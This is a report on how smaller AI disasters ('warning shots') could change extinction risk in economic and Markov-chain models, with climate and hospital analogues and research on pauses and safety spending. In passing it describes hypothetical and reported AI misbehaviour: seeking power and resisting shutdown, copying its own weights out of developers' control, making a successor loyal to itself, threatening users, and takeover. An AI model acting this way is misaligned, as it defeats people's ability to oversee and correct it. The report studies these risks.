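# Smaller AI disasters as warning shots in models of extinction risk

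## What is a warning shot, and what do models without one assume?

In writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an AI failure or disaster that humanity survives and that could lead people to act against a worse one. The worst case in this literature is extinction: AI systems more capable than people, pursuing aims that nobody intended, might kill everyone. Many specialists take the possibility seriously. When Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

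A smaller AI disaster might happen before an extinction-level one. It might frighten governments into regulating AI or persuade companies to slow down, or it might change nothing. The response affects the later chance of extinction, but many economic models of advanced AI cannot represent it. In these binary models, AI leads either to extinction or to continued growth.

### Hazard and survival

The extinction hazard is the chance per unit of time that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year. The chance of surviving one year is 0.99, of surviving two years 0.99 × 0.99, and of surviving forty years about 0.67. Economists usually treat time as continuous and write the survival probability as

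S(T) = e^(−δT),

where δ is the hazard and T the number of years. With δ = 0.01 and T = 40 this again gives about 0.67. Over a century it gives 0.37, and over a long enough stretch it goes to zero, so anyone who expects humanity to have a very long future must expect the hazard to fall at some point.

If an AI disaster happens in year ten and people respond well, so that the hazard halves for the remaining thirty years, the chance of surviving all forty rises from 67% to 78%. If they respond badly and the hazard doubles, the chance drops to 50%. A calculation that fixes the hazard at 1% throughout gives 67% in both cases.

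### A model with two endings

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the best example of such a calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that society chooses T, the number of years for which it will use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g, so that consumption ends up at c = c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries an extinction hazard δ, so that the world survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors consume c forever after, and death has a utility of zero. Society therefore picks T to maximize

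e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where N is the population, ρ the rate at which society discounts the future, and u the utility of a given level of consumption.

N and ρ scale the whole expression and drop out of the decision. What remains is a trade between one more year of growth and one more year of danger, and the two balance where

v(c) = g/δ.

The term v(c), defined as u(c)/(u′(c)c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person is around $40,000. The figure rises as people get richer.

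If g = 10% and δ = 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should keep using the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, v rises in step with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to rise by 4. The best choice is then forty years of AI use, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, utility has an upper limit, and the best choice is 4.5 years of use, for a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2% instead, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using the AI under either utility function. Jones says that both hazard rates are made up. His main result is that the answer is very sensitive to them and to the curvature of utility.

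Jones also models a single gamble in which adopting AI either kills every human at once, with probability δ, or permanently speeds up growth. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and growth of 10%, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves ordinary mortality, the limit rises to 29%, because the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of longer lives.

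Neither version allows for a disaster that kills a million people. In the first, society chooses T at the start and never revises it in response to damage along the way. In the second, all the danger occurs in a single moment. Both also assume that once the AI has run its course, or the gamble has paid off, nothing further threatens the survivors.

In his conclusion, Jones notes that the model treats "10% of the population dies each period" as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Either way, any one person has a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two should not count as equal, and that this could justify more caution. They also differ in that the survivors of a disaster that kills 10% of the population can learn from it and switch the AI off, while extinction leaves nobody to do so. A model in which society chooses once and never revises its choice cannot capture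 this difference, whatever value is placed on the lives lost.

His later paper supplies one thing the first omitted, which is spending on safety. Society gives up part of its income for about ten years, the spending lowers the extinction risk, and at the end of the period the extinction either happens or does not. From a baseline risk of 1%, of which spending could remove at most half, the optimal outlay comes to 15.8% of GDP. Jones motivates the exercise with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans made that sacrifice while people around them were dying. In the model they have to make theirs beforehand, on the strength of an estimate, and no harm short of extinction can ever prompt them to revise it. (Jones refers readers who want a richer framework for the trade-off to a review by Growiec and Prettner.)

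The single-gamble version of the binary model can accommodate warning shots if δ is read as a net figure that already allows for scares and corrections. But δ then combines how likely the scares are, whether people respond and whether the response helps, so none of these can be examined separately. This reading fails in the year-by-year version, which assumes a constant hazard. The hazard can change after a disaster, and a society able to stop in year five would choose differently from one that has to commit itself at the start. A model with room for a warning shot needs at least four states: the time before it, the time after it, extinction and lasting safety.

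### Where the term comes from

"Warning shot" is an old military phrase. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the introductory AI risk site AISafety.info, traces its use in the AI safety literature to *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post uses the term in passing and never defines it.

Christiano describes a world that depends on automated systems, some of which have learned to seek influence for themselves. He expects such systems to fail badly from time to time. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid a shutdown. He thinks people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and that preventing it would be expensive. So society may not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot". He adds that if people do well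 at catching small failures early, they may get no medium-sized warning shots. Eventually they would reach a point where they could not recover from many automated systems failing together.

Christiano suggested that a warning shot might be necessary for a serious response, but he left open whether it would be sufficient and gave a reason why it might never come. The phrase now tends to carry a more hopeful meaning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes a common prediction that a limited disaster will serve as a "Chernobyl moment" for the technology.

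### Narrow and wide definitions

Later writers filled in the definition that Christiano left out, but they disagreed. The narrowest definition comes from *Warning shot*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. An event therefore qualifies only if it does harm on a global scale and leaves the world safer. The second condition is deliberate, since earlier versions in the page's edit history also made a lower probability of existential catastrophe part of the definition.

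The same page uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, harmful or not, and gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example. It also notes that people sometimes use the term interchangeably with "warning shot".

Others define the term much more broadly. AISafety.info's entry counts any AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, such as a system trying to take over a data center and failing before it does significant harm. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, goes further and applies the term to cases in which people see and correct a fairly weak AI system that is seeking power its makers did not intend it to have. Researchers might even provoke this behavior deliberately in a contained environment. Such cases need not hurt anyone or become public, though Carlsmith thinks such evidence "should make us sit up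 straight".

Whether the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania counts as a warning shot depends on the definition. AISafety.info calls it a notable one, but the EA Forum definition excludes it because it was not a global catastrophe. The accident did harm too small to measure, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalog of such events compiled by Jeffrey Heninger. It still reinforced a tightening of safety rules already under way, and American companies did not start building any new nuclear plants for decades.

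A warning shot differs from a fire alarm. A fire alarm, in a sense that AI Impacts takes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it too. When a bell rings in an office, people get up partly because nobody will think them foolish for leaving. A disaster can have this effect, but so could a joint public statement, and after many disasters people worry without saying so publicly.

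Both near misses and partial catastrophes can be warning shots. In this report, they differ only in the damage done. A near miss could have caused serious harm but caused little or none, as when a system nearly escapes its developers' control. A partial catastrophe does great harm but leaves humanity able to recover and respond.

### Is a warning shot something anyone can observe?

Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, doubts that the term describes anything in the world and argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In his usage, nothing bad happens in a warning shot. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at an approaching car and kill the people in it, newspapers report a shooting, not a warning shot. Because a true warning shot is harmless, people can always interpret it as no sign of danger. An event that alarms one observer may look to another like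 a minor bug that the developers patched the same week. Gwern calls the definition "viciously circular", and a person who promises to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot is therefore promising only to be persuaded by whatever turns out to persuade them.

His main example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, which threatened some of its users. The threats were funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. Gwern compares them to a small child coldly announcing that he will kill you. People made memes of Sydney and set its words to music, Microsoft patched the behavior, and the episode became a joke that later chatbots could repeat without alarming anyone. Gwern argues that any early attempt by an AI system at deception or escape will look similarly amateurish, so people waiting for a warning shot should say what they expect one to look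 like. He makes the same point about the near misses of the Cold War. Some people take them as evidence that nuclear war came terrifyingly close, while others think the danger was overblown because no nuclear weapon has destroyed a city since 1945.

Gwern's definition and the EA Forum's cannot both be right, because the first requires a warning shot to do no harm and the second requires it to be a global catastrophe. Gwern's complaint about circularity is sound, however, and applies to any definition that includes people's reaction. If a warning shot is by definition a catastrophe that lowers existential risk, no evidence could show that warning shots fail to lower it, because disasters that people ignored are not counted. Covid-19 is hard to classify under such a definition, since one would first have to settle whether the pandemic made the world safer. AISafety.info suggests that it could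 be a warning shot about biological risks, while AI Impacts finds that the suspicion of a laboratory origin led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but to no significant change in policy.

The solution is to define a warning shot as a partial catastrophe or smaller incident that could make people act on a larger danger, whether or not they do. Recent writing has moved in this direction. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It says that the default response could be good or bad. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from the summer of 2026, distinguishes a warning shot from a successful one, which must be followed by effective action. Its candidates include a near miss in which developers catch an AI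 system copying its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) out of their control.

The new definition helps in that last example because whether a system tried to copy itself doesn't depend on how people react. Investigators can look for the answer in the logs. The word "could" still requires some judgment, since someone has to argue that the incident and the larger danger have a common cause. A chatbot's threats might reveal a flaw that more capable systems will share, or only that it was imitating melodrama from its training text. People will keep disagreeing about such cases, and Gwern is right that many will settle on the comfortable reading. But this definition treats their complacency as one possible response to a warning shot, with its own effect on the hazard, rather than as a reason to say that none occurred.

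## How can a smaller disaster change the later chance of extinction?

The simplest sequential model has four states: before a warning shot, after a warning shot, lasting safety, and extinction. The version below is an illustration made for this report, with invented rates.

Extinction and lasting safety are both final. Lasting safety means the risk of extinction has fallen to zero and will stay there, perhaps because researchers have learned to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, or because governments have permanently ruled out dangerous ones. Before a warning shot, humanity can go extinct at a rate of x₀ a year, reach safety at a rate of s₀, or receive a warning at a rate of w. A rate of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance in any one year. After a warning, the extinction rate becomes x₁ and the safety rate becomes s₁. These new rates include all the effects of the disaster,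 both the damage it does and how people respond.

In the four-state model, a warning can change the chance of eventual extinction only because there is a safe state to reach. If s₀ and s₁ were both zero, extinction would eventually be certain, and a warning could only affect when it happened.

### Working out the probabilities

Suppose for the moment that no warning can occur. Over a very short time dt, the chance of extinction is x₀dt and the chance of reaching safety is s₀dt. Usually neither happens, and humanity is back where it started, with the same eventual extinction probability q₀ as before. So

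q₀ = x₀dt + (1 − x₀dt − s₀dt) × q₀,

and solving for q₀ gives

q₀ = x₀/(x₀ + s₀).

In other words, the odds of extinction against safety are x₀ to s₀. The same argument for the period after a warning gives

q₁ = x₁/(x₁ + s₁).

If warnings can occur, there is a third way out of the starting state, and it leads to a world whose eventual extinction probability is q₁. The overall probability of extinction is then

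P = (x₀ + w·q₁)/(x₀ + s₀ + w).

Suppose x₀ is 0.02, s₀ is 0.03 and w is 0.05. The response to a warning halves the extinction rate to 0.01 and raises the safety rate to 0.04. Then q₀ is 40%, q₁ is 20% and P is 30%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds that all start before a warning, 200 go extinct without one and 300 reach safety without one. The other 500 get a warning, after which 100 go extinct and 400 become safe. In total, 300 worlds go extinct, compared with 400 if warnings had been impossible.

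*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) divides existential risk from AI in much the same way, into a branch that passes through a civilization-scale catastrophe and one that does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. It adds that blaming the final outcome on the catastrophe requires a further account of how the catastrophe contributed to it. In the 1,000-world example, 100 of the 500 worlds that receive a warning later perish, even though the warning made none of them more dangerous. Without it, 200 of those 500 would have perished.

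### How often and how well

The formula for P is easier to read as a weighted average. Let m be the probability that a warning arrives before either extinction or safety:

m = w/(x₀ + s₀ + w).

Then

P = (1 − m)·q₀ + m·q₁.

The overall risk of extinction, P, always lies between q₀, the risk if no warning comes, and q₁, the risk if one does. The possibility of a warning therefore lowers the overall risk only if q₁ is below q₀. The change in risk is P − q₀ = m(q₁ − q₀), where m is the chance of a warning, so a higher m makes the effect larger, whether it is good or bad.

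A good response to warnings lowers P only slightly if warnings are rare. Suppose w is 0.001, so that a warning would occur about once in a thousand years if nothing else happened first. Only 2% of worlds then get one in time, and P is 39.6%, compared with 40% if there were no warnings. Even a response that removed all further danger would lower P only to 39.2%. If w is instead 0.5, about 91% of worlds get a warning and P falls to 22%.

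With the original rates, even the best possible response to a warning cannot bring P below 20%, because no warning occurs in 200 of the 1,000 worlds. Waiting for a warning shot before acting therefore means accepting that part of the risk.

A warning shot can also occur without helping. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers whether each type of incident would come early enough for people to act and whether it would turn them against further AI development. A pandemic that somebody caused with the help of AI might do neither. Governments could be too busy with the outbreak to regulate AI while its development continued at nearly the same pace, and the disease would give people a reason to use more AI in medicine. Covid-19, which caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths according to the post, led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. A disaster could therefore kill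 millions of people and leave q₁ no lower than q₀.

If q₁ is higher than q₀, warnings raise the chance of extinction, and more frequent warnings raise it further. Suppose that after a disaster the extinction rate rises to 0.03 and the safety rate drops to 0.02. Then q₁ is 60%, and raising w from 0.05 to 0.5 increases P from 50% to 58%. A disaster might have this effect because of how people react, for example if a scare makes rival developers hurry, a case that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* analyzes. It might also leave humanity weaker.

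Hospital infections are an example of an intermediate event that does direct damage. Medical statisticians study them with an extended illness-death model, which has the same shape as the four-state model. A patient may or may not catch an infection, and either dies or goes home. *Stacked probability plots of the extended illness-death model using constant transition hazards* (Grodd, Weber and Wolkewitz, 2024) models ventilated patients who may develop pneumonia, using rates loosely based on a trial. Pneumonia doubles the daily death rate, from 0.003 to 0.006, and cuts the discharge rate from 0.01 to 0.001. By the formulas above, q₀ is 23% and q₁ is 86%. A treatment that halves the rate of pneumonia, from 0.01 to 0.005, and does nothing else lowers overall mortality from 50% to 40%.

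Some writers on existential risk expect a global collapse to raise the later chance of extinction. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a forum post, presents a calculator that treats civilization as moving between states, including preindustrial, industrial and the present "time of perils", until it either goes extinct or settles other star systems. The author's early guess was that humanity now has a 52% chance of settling other star systems, and that a collapse to preindustrial technology would cut this to 23%. Since every failure in this model ends in extinction, the chance of extinction is 48% without the collapse (q₀) and 77% after it (q₁).

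The author warns readers not to take these numbers too seriously, and other inputs give a much smaller gap. In an optimistic scenario in the same post, the chance of success falls from 70% to 59% after a collapse to preindustrial conditions, and to 69% after a collapse that leaves industry standing. David Denkenberger, who reviewed the post, put the corresponding figures at 62%, 45% and 57%. All of these estimates are lower after a collapse, but they concern disasters large enough to destroy modern industry. An AI accident could be a partial catastrophe that leaves the survivors with nearly all their wealth and knowledge. The response to it would then affect the later chance of extinction far more than the damage would.

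### Slower is not always safer

Suppose people respond to a disaster by halving the pace of everything to do with AI. The extinction rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the safety rate from 0.03 to 0.015. The odds remain two to three, so q₁ is still 40%.

The response would still look like a success for some time, because the chance of extinction over the first ten years would be about 9% instead of 16%. But in the slower world, fewer people would also have reached lasting safety by then, so more of the risk would lie ahead. The delay is valuable in itself to anyone alive during it, but it doesn't lower the eventual probability of extinction unless people use it to change the ratio of x₁ to s₁.

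The table below compares some possible responses, with the rates before the warning as they were.

| After the warning | x₁ | s₁ | q₁ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 40% | 40% |
| Both rates halve | 0.01 | 0.015 | 40% | 40% |
| Only the extinction rate halves | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% | 32.5% |
| Only the safety rate halves | 0.02 | 0.015 | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| The extinction rate halves and the safety rate falls by two-thirds | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 45% |

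In the last row, each year is half as dangerous as before, but humanity is more likely to go extinct because it spends longer in danger. Conversely, if a response tripled the safety rate to 0.09 and raised the extinction rate to 0.03, each year would be more dangerous, but q₁ would be only 25%.

Real hospital data come close to the case in which both rates halve. As a test of their tool, Grodd and colleagues calculated daily rates for a sample of 756 patients from a study of infections caught in hospital. After an infection, the death rate was 0.013 a day, compared with 0.024 before. Someone who looked only at those two numbers might conclude that infections protect patients. But the discharge rate had also fallen, from 0.074 to 0.035, so infected patients were dying more slowly and also going home more slowly. The formulas put the eventual chance of death at 24.8% before an infection and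 27.4% after one. (Patients who catch infections may differ from the others in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the infection itself.)

Slower technological progress may lower the safety rate alone or both rates together, depending on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish the risk of possessing a technology from the risk of developing it. If each new technology is like an experiment with a fixed chance of killing everyone, doing the same experiments at a different speed doesn't change the total risk. Only skipping some of them would reduce it. If the danger comes from living with existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, slower progress means more years of exposure before something better replaces them. They imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be much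 lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Their result about existing technologies depends on every technology moving at the same speed. They note that supporting vaccines while holding back research that makes dangerous germs easier to engineer could do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. In the four-state model, such a response would lower x₁ without lowering s₁.

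### When the response fades

So far the response lasts until extinction or safety. Real precautions may lapse as memories fade and budgets shrink. To allow for this, suppose that the response wears off at a rate f, after which the old rates x₀ and s₀ return and no further warnings occur. The eventual extinction probability after a warning becomes

q₁ = (x₁ + f·q₀)/(x₁ + s₁ + f).

If f is 0.05, a response would last 20 years on average if nothing else ended it first. In the original example, q₁ is then (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4)/0.10, or 30%, and P rises from 30% to 35%, which removes half of the benefit.

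Fading halves the benefit because the response fades at a rate of 0.05, which is also the combined rate of extinction and safety after the warning. The outcome is therefore as likely to come before the response fades as after it. In general, fading multiplies the benefit by (x₁ + s₁)/(x₁ + s₁ + f). A response that lasted five years on average would leave P at 38%, and one that lasted a century would lower it to about 32%.

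How long a response needs to last therefore depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that after a warning, both extinction and safety came ten times as fast, at rates of 0.1 and 0.4. If the response lasted 20 years on average instead of permanently, q₁ would rise only from 20% to 22%, because people would usually have reached one outcome or the other within about two years. A brief period of attention might be enough if AI development moves quickly, but rules that lapse after a decade or two will do little if the dangerous period lasts for generations.

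Allowing further warnings lowers P somewhat. If each new warning restores the full response, and each response fades at the same rate as before, P is 33%, which is better than 35%. But the further warnings could themselves be disasters, and P doesn't include the harm they do.

These calculations assume that once the response to a warning lapses, the world is as dangerous as if there had been no warning. If researchers had learned something in the meantime and retained it, the risk would not return all the way to q₀.

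These formulas also assume that each rate depends only on the current state, not on how long the world has been in it, which makes the model a continuous-time Markov chain. So a response that has lasted fifteen years is no more likely to lapse in the next year than one that began yesterday, which seems doubtful for laws and budgets. The rates also stay the same as AI becomes more capable, so a warning in year one has the same effect as one in year thirty.

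Ismam's *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov chains* recommends this kind of model for extinction risks. Its worked example uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for eleven dangers and lets some of the rates change over time, but it has only one state in which humanity is alive, so no disaster can be survived and then alter the other risks. Ismam suggests adding "elevated states", such as a world that is 3°C warmer and therefore closer to war. Ismam could not think of an existential risk for which the past mattered much once the present state of the world was known. The response to a disaster is a plausible exception, since it may depend on how recent the disaster was. Adding states can capture some of this dependence. One state can represent the world after a warning, and it could be split into a decade of alarm followed by a longer period of declining interest.

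Grodd and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared constant rates with actual patient records. In the model, infections accumulated from the first day, while in the records they did not rise steeply until the fourth. They recommend constant rates for planning a study or getting a first impression, and more detailed methods for the final analysis. The four-state model should also be used only for a first impression. It can show which quantities matter and in which direction, but its percentages are not forecasts.

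### Tipping points in the climate

Climate economists have built much larger models in which one harmful event changes the chances of the next. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, adds three tipping points to DICE, William Nordhaus's standard model of the economy and the climate. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which some part of the climate changes irreversibly. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger each one.

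The conference draft, Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), models three tipping points. One raises the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 5°C. Another halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere. The third makes economic damage grow with the cube of the temperature rise instead of the square.

A planner in the model decides each year how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions. The planner believes that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the present temperature and 7.8°C above the level of 1900. If the temperature rise goes from T to a higher value T′, still below that ceiling, the chance of crossing any one threshold is

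h = (T′ − T)/(7.8 − T).

Warming from 1°C to 1.1°C has about a 1.5% chance of triggering each tipping point. If the world has already crossed the threshold that makes the climate more sensitive, the same amount of carbon dioxide eventually produces two-thirds more warming. The increase is then about 0.17°C instead of 0.1°C, and the chance of triggering each remaining tipping point is about 2.5%. Crossing one threshold can therefore make the others more likely to be crossed by raising the temperature. When the world warms without tipping, the planner also learns that the thresholds must be above the temperature reached.

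Each of the three tipping points may or may not have occurred, so the world can be in any of eight conditions. Lemoine and Traeger first find the best policy for the condition in which all three have occurred. They use that answer to solve the conditions in which one is still to come, and continue backward to the condition in which none has occurred. The four-state model follows the same order on a smaller scale, since one must calculate q₁ before P.

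In the draft, accounting for all three tipping points raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 per ton of carbon dioxide and lowers peak warming from nearly 4°C to just under 3°C. In the published article, the tax also nearly doubles and the peak falls by about 1°C. Most of this comes from the tipping points' separate effects. According to the draft, their interaction makes the increase in the 2015 tax only 5% larger than the sum of those effects, but it makes the increase in the 2050 tax 30% larger.

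Temperature need not be the only link. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, criticize Lemoine and Traeger for defining their tipping points loosely and choosing the likelihoods arbitrarily. They use five specific ones, with rates that they base on a survey of experts, and they let each event change the rates of the others directly:

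Bᵢ = bᵢ × (1 + Σⱼ Iⱼ·fᵢⱼ).

Here bᵢ is the basic rate for tipping point i, Iⱼ is 1 if tipping point j has already occurred and 0 otherwise, and fᵢⱼ is the proportional change that j makes to the rate of i. The change from x₀ to x₁ is of the same kind, so halving the extinction rate after a warning corresponds to an f of −0.5.

The sign of f can depend on which of two events happens first. If the Greenland ice sheet starts to disintegrate, a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation becomes more likely, but if the circulation collapses first, the ice sheet becomes less likely to disintegrate. Cai and colleagues find that these links matter little on average, raising the present cost that their model assigns to a ton of carbon dioxide from $109 to $116. The links matter much more in some of the model's possible histories. Passing a tipping point usually weakens the case for cutting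 emissions, because nobody can prevent that damage anymore. Losing the Greenland ice sheet strengthens the case, because the more harmful collapse of the ocean circulation has not yet happened and has become more likely.

The planners in these models normally respond to each event in the best way available, but it is uncertain whether people would do so after an AI disaster. Lemoine and Traeger also consider planners who respond badly. A planner who follows a moderate climate policy until 2050 and then switches to the best one, or switches sooner if a tipping point occurs, loses $1.9 trillion compared with following the best policy from the start. The loss is $2.7 trillion if the planner switches only after a tipping point, and $3.9 trillion if the planner switches only after a second one.

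## Which responses would lower the risk, and by how much?

After a disaster, regulators might block the most dangerous uses of AI, developers might slow down, and researchers might work on the flaw that the disaster revealed. The four-state model has to take the effects of these responses as given, so comparing them requires a model of where the danger comes from. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developed such a model in two papers from November 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers competing companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same hazard equation for competing countries.

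### A hazard with two sources

The equation covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Over this period capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. At full speed that takes 18 months. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the first half of the rise takes 15 months and the second half only three. The hazard per month is

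λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of running systems of capability F for a month. The pace, Ḟ, is the capability gained per month, and k(F) is the danger of each unit gained. The product k(F)Ḟ is the step hazard, which comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−S) scales down both hazards, so adding 0.69 to S halves them.

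The event is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. People might survive it but could not recover from it, so it corresponds to extinction in the four-state model, not to a partial catastrophe. The danger ends if AI reaches the top of the scale while people still control it, perhaps because such a system could help make its successors safe. That outcome therefore corresponds to lasting safety.

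When developers give 5% of their computing power to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year. A year of research therefore cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to e^(−1.03), or about 36%, of what it would otherwise have been, and two years cut it to 13%. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a single developer at full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

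These numbers rest on forecasters' judgments, not measurements. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a group of forecasters supposed "for the sake of example" that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that strict risk assessment could reduce this to around 40%. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start, then solved for the research productivity that would produce it. Lowering the risk from 75% to 40% means cutting H from 1.39 to 0.51, or to 37% of its former level, so the figure of 0.36 largely restates the forecasters' guess. Gan also reports results for a starting risk of 25%.

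### Blocking dangerous deployments

A rule that keeps a dangerous system from operating removes its state hazard and so lowers the extinction rate, but it doesn't reduce the step hazard if developers keep training stronger systems. In Gan's numbers, state and step hazards contribute equally, and three-quarters of the total hazard, H, comes from the upper half of the capability scale. If regulators could stop every system in that upper half from operating, and nothing else changed, H would fall by three-eighths, from 1.39 to 0.87, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%.

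A ban on public release would achieve less, because the developer could still run the system internally. The ban might also slow the growth of safety knowledge. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when a developer studies the systems it has deployed.

The AI Futures Project discusses a case very close to a warning shot, in which a company catches its AI trying to make the next model loyal to that AI instead of to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the forecasters would rather the company withdraw the model and wait until good safeguards exist. They propose that outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and that the government cap it, for example at 1% a month.

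Such rules depend on the people who enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI, a US government body that tests AI systems, to evaluate new models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. A law passed hurriedly after a disaster could easily have the same weakness.

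A risk cap also requires safety knowledge that may not exist yet. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the combined cap. To meet the cap, safety knowledge (S) would have to reach 4.05, which would take 17.2 months even if developers used all their computing power for safety research. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months. Gan allows 30 months for the whole takeoff, after which a foreign rival might catch up, so in that case the government would have to loosen the cap or accept a longer delay.

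### Why delay needs safety research

State and step hazard correspond to the risks that Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish, of possessing a technology and of developing it. If safety knowledge never grows, the total is

H = ∫₀¹ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF,

and the pace appears only in the first term, where a lower pace makes H larger. Gan gives the example of a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

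In the four-state model, slower development lowers both rates. In Gan's model, the odds between them shift mainly as safety knowledge grows. A month's delay at the start adds 0.086 to S, which removes about 8.6% of the 1.39 of hazard still ahead, or 0.119. The delay also keeps the current system in operation for another month, but at the start this adds only 0.002 of hazard, so the net reduction is 0.117. As capability rises, the hazard added by waiting grows and the hazard still ahead shrinks. By month 15.9, a further month's delay adds more hazard than it removes, unless developers use it to do more safety research than usual.

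A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything, but only if chips keep accumulating during the pause. Developers then resume with more computing power and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. This result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If haste makes mistakes more likely, the rush after the pause could raise the risk, so this is a poor reason to pause.

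### Redirecting safety research

More safety research lowers the extinction rate without necessarily delaying AI capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a shift of computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. Every level of capability still arrives on its original date, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. Returns diminish quickly, though, and doubling the share of computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

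A disaster could also show researchers what to work on, which extra computing power cannot do. Gan doesn't model this, but the paper on competing companies varies how much researchers learn each month. If they learned 25% more, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would speed up, because another month's delay would now remove less danger. They would put 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. In the cases Gan reports with more productive research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

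The lesson also has to apply to later systems. Gan finds that a twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the risk by 60 points under the usual assumptions, but by 44 if half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete over the course of the takeoff. A fix for one chatbot's odd behavior might become obsolete much faster than that, while a better way of detecting deception might last.

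### Pauses by one country or two

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, which starts six months behind the leader and learns from the leader's advances. The second country accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the leader halted, the second country would catch up in twelve months. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. Both countries continue their safety research during the pauses.

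| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff, danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% | 79% |

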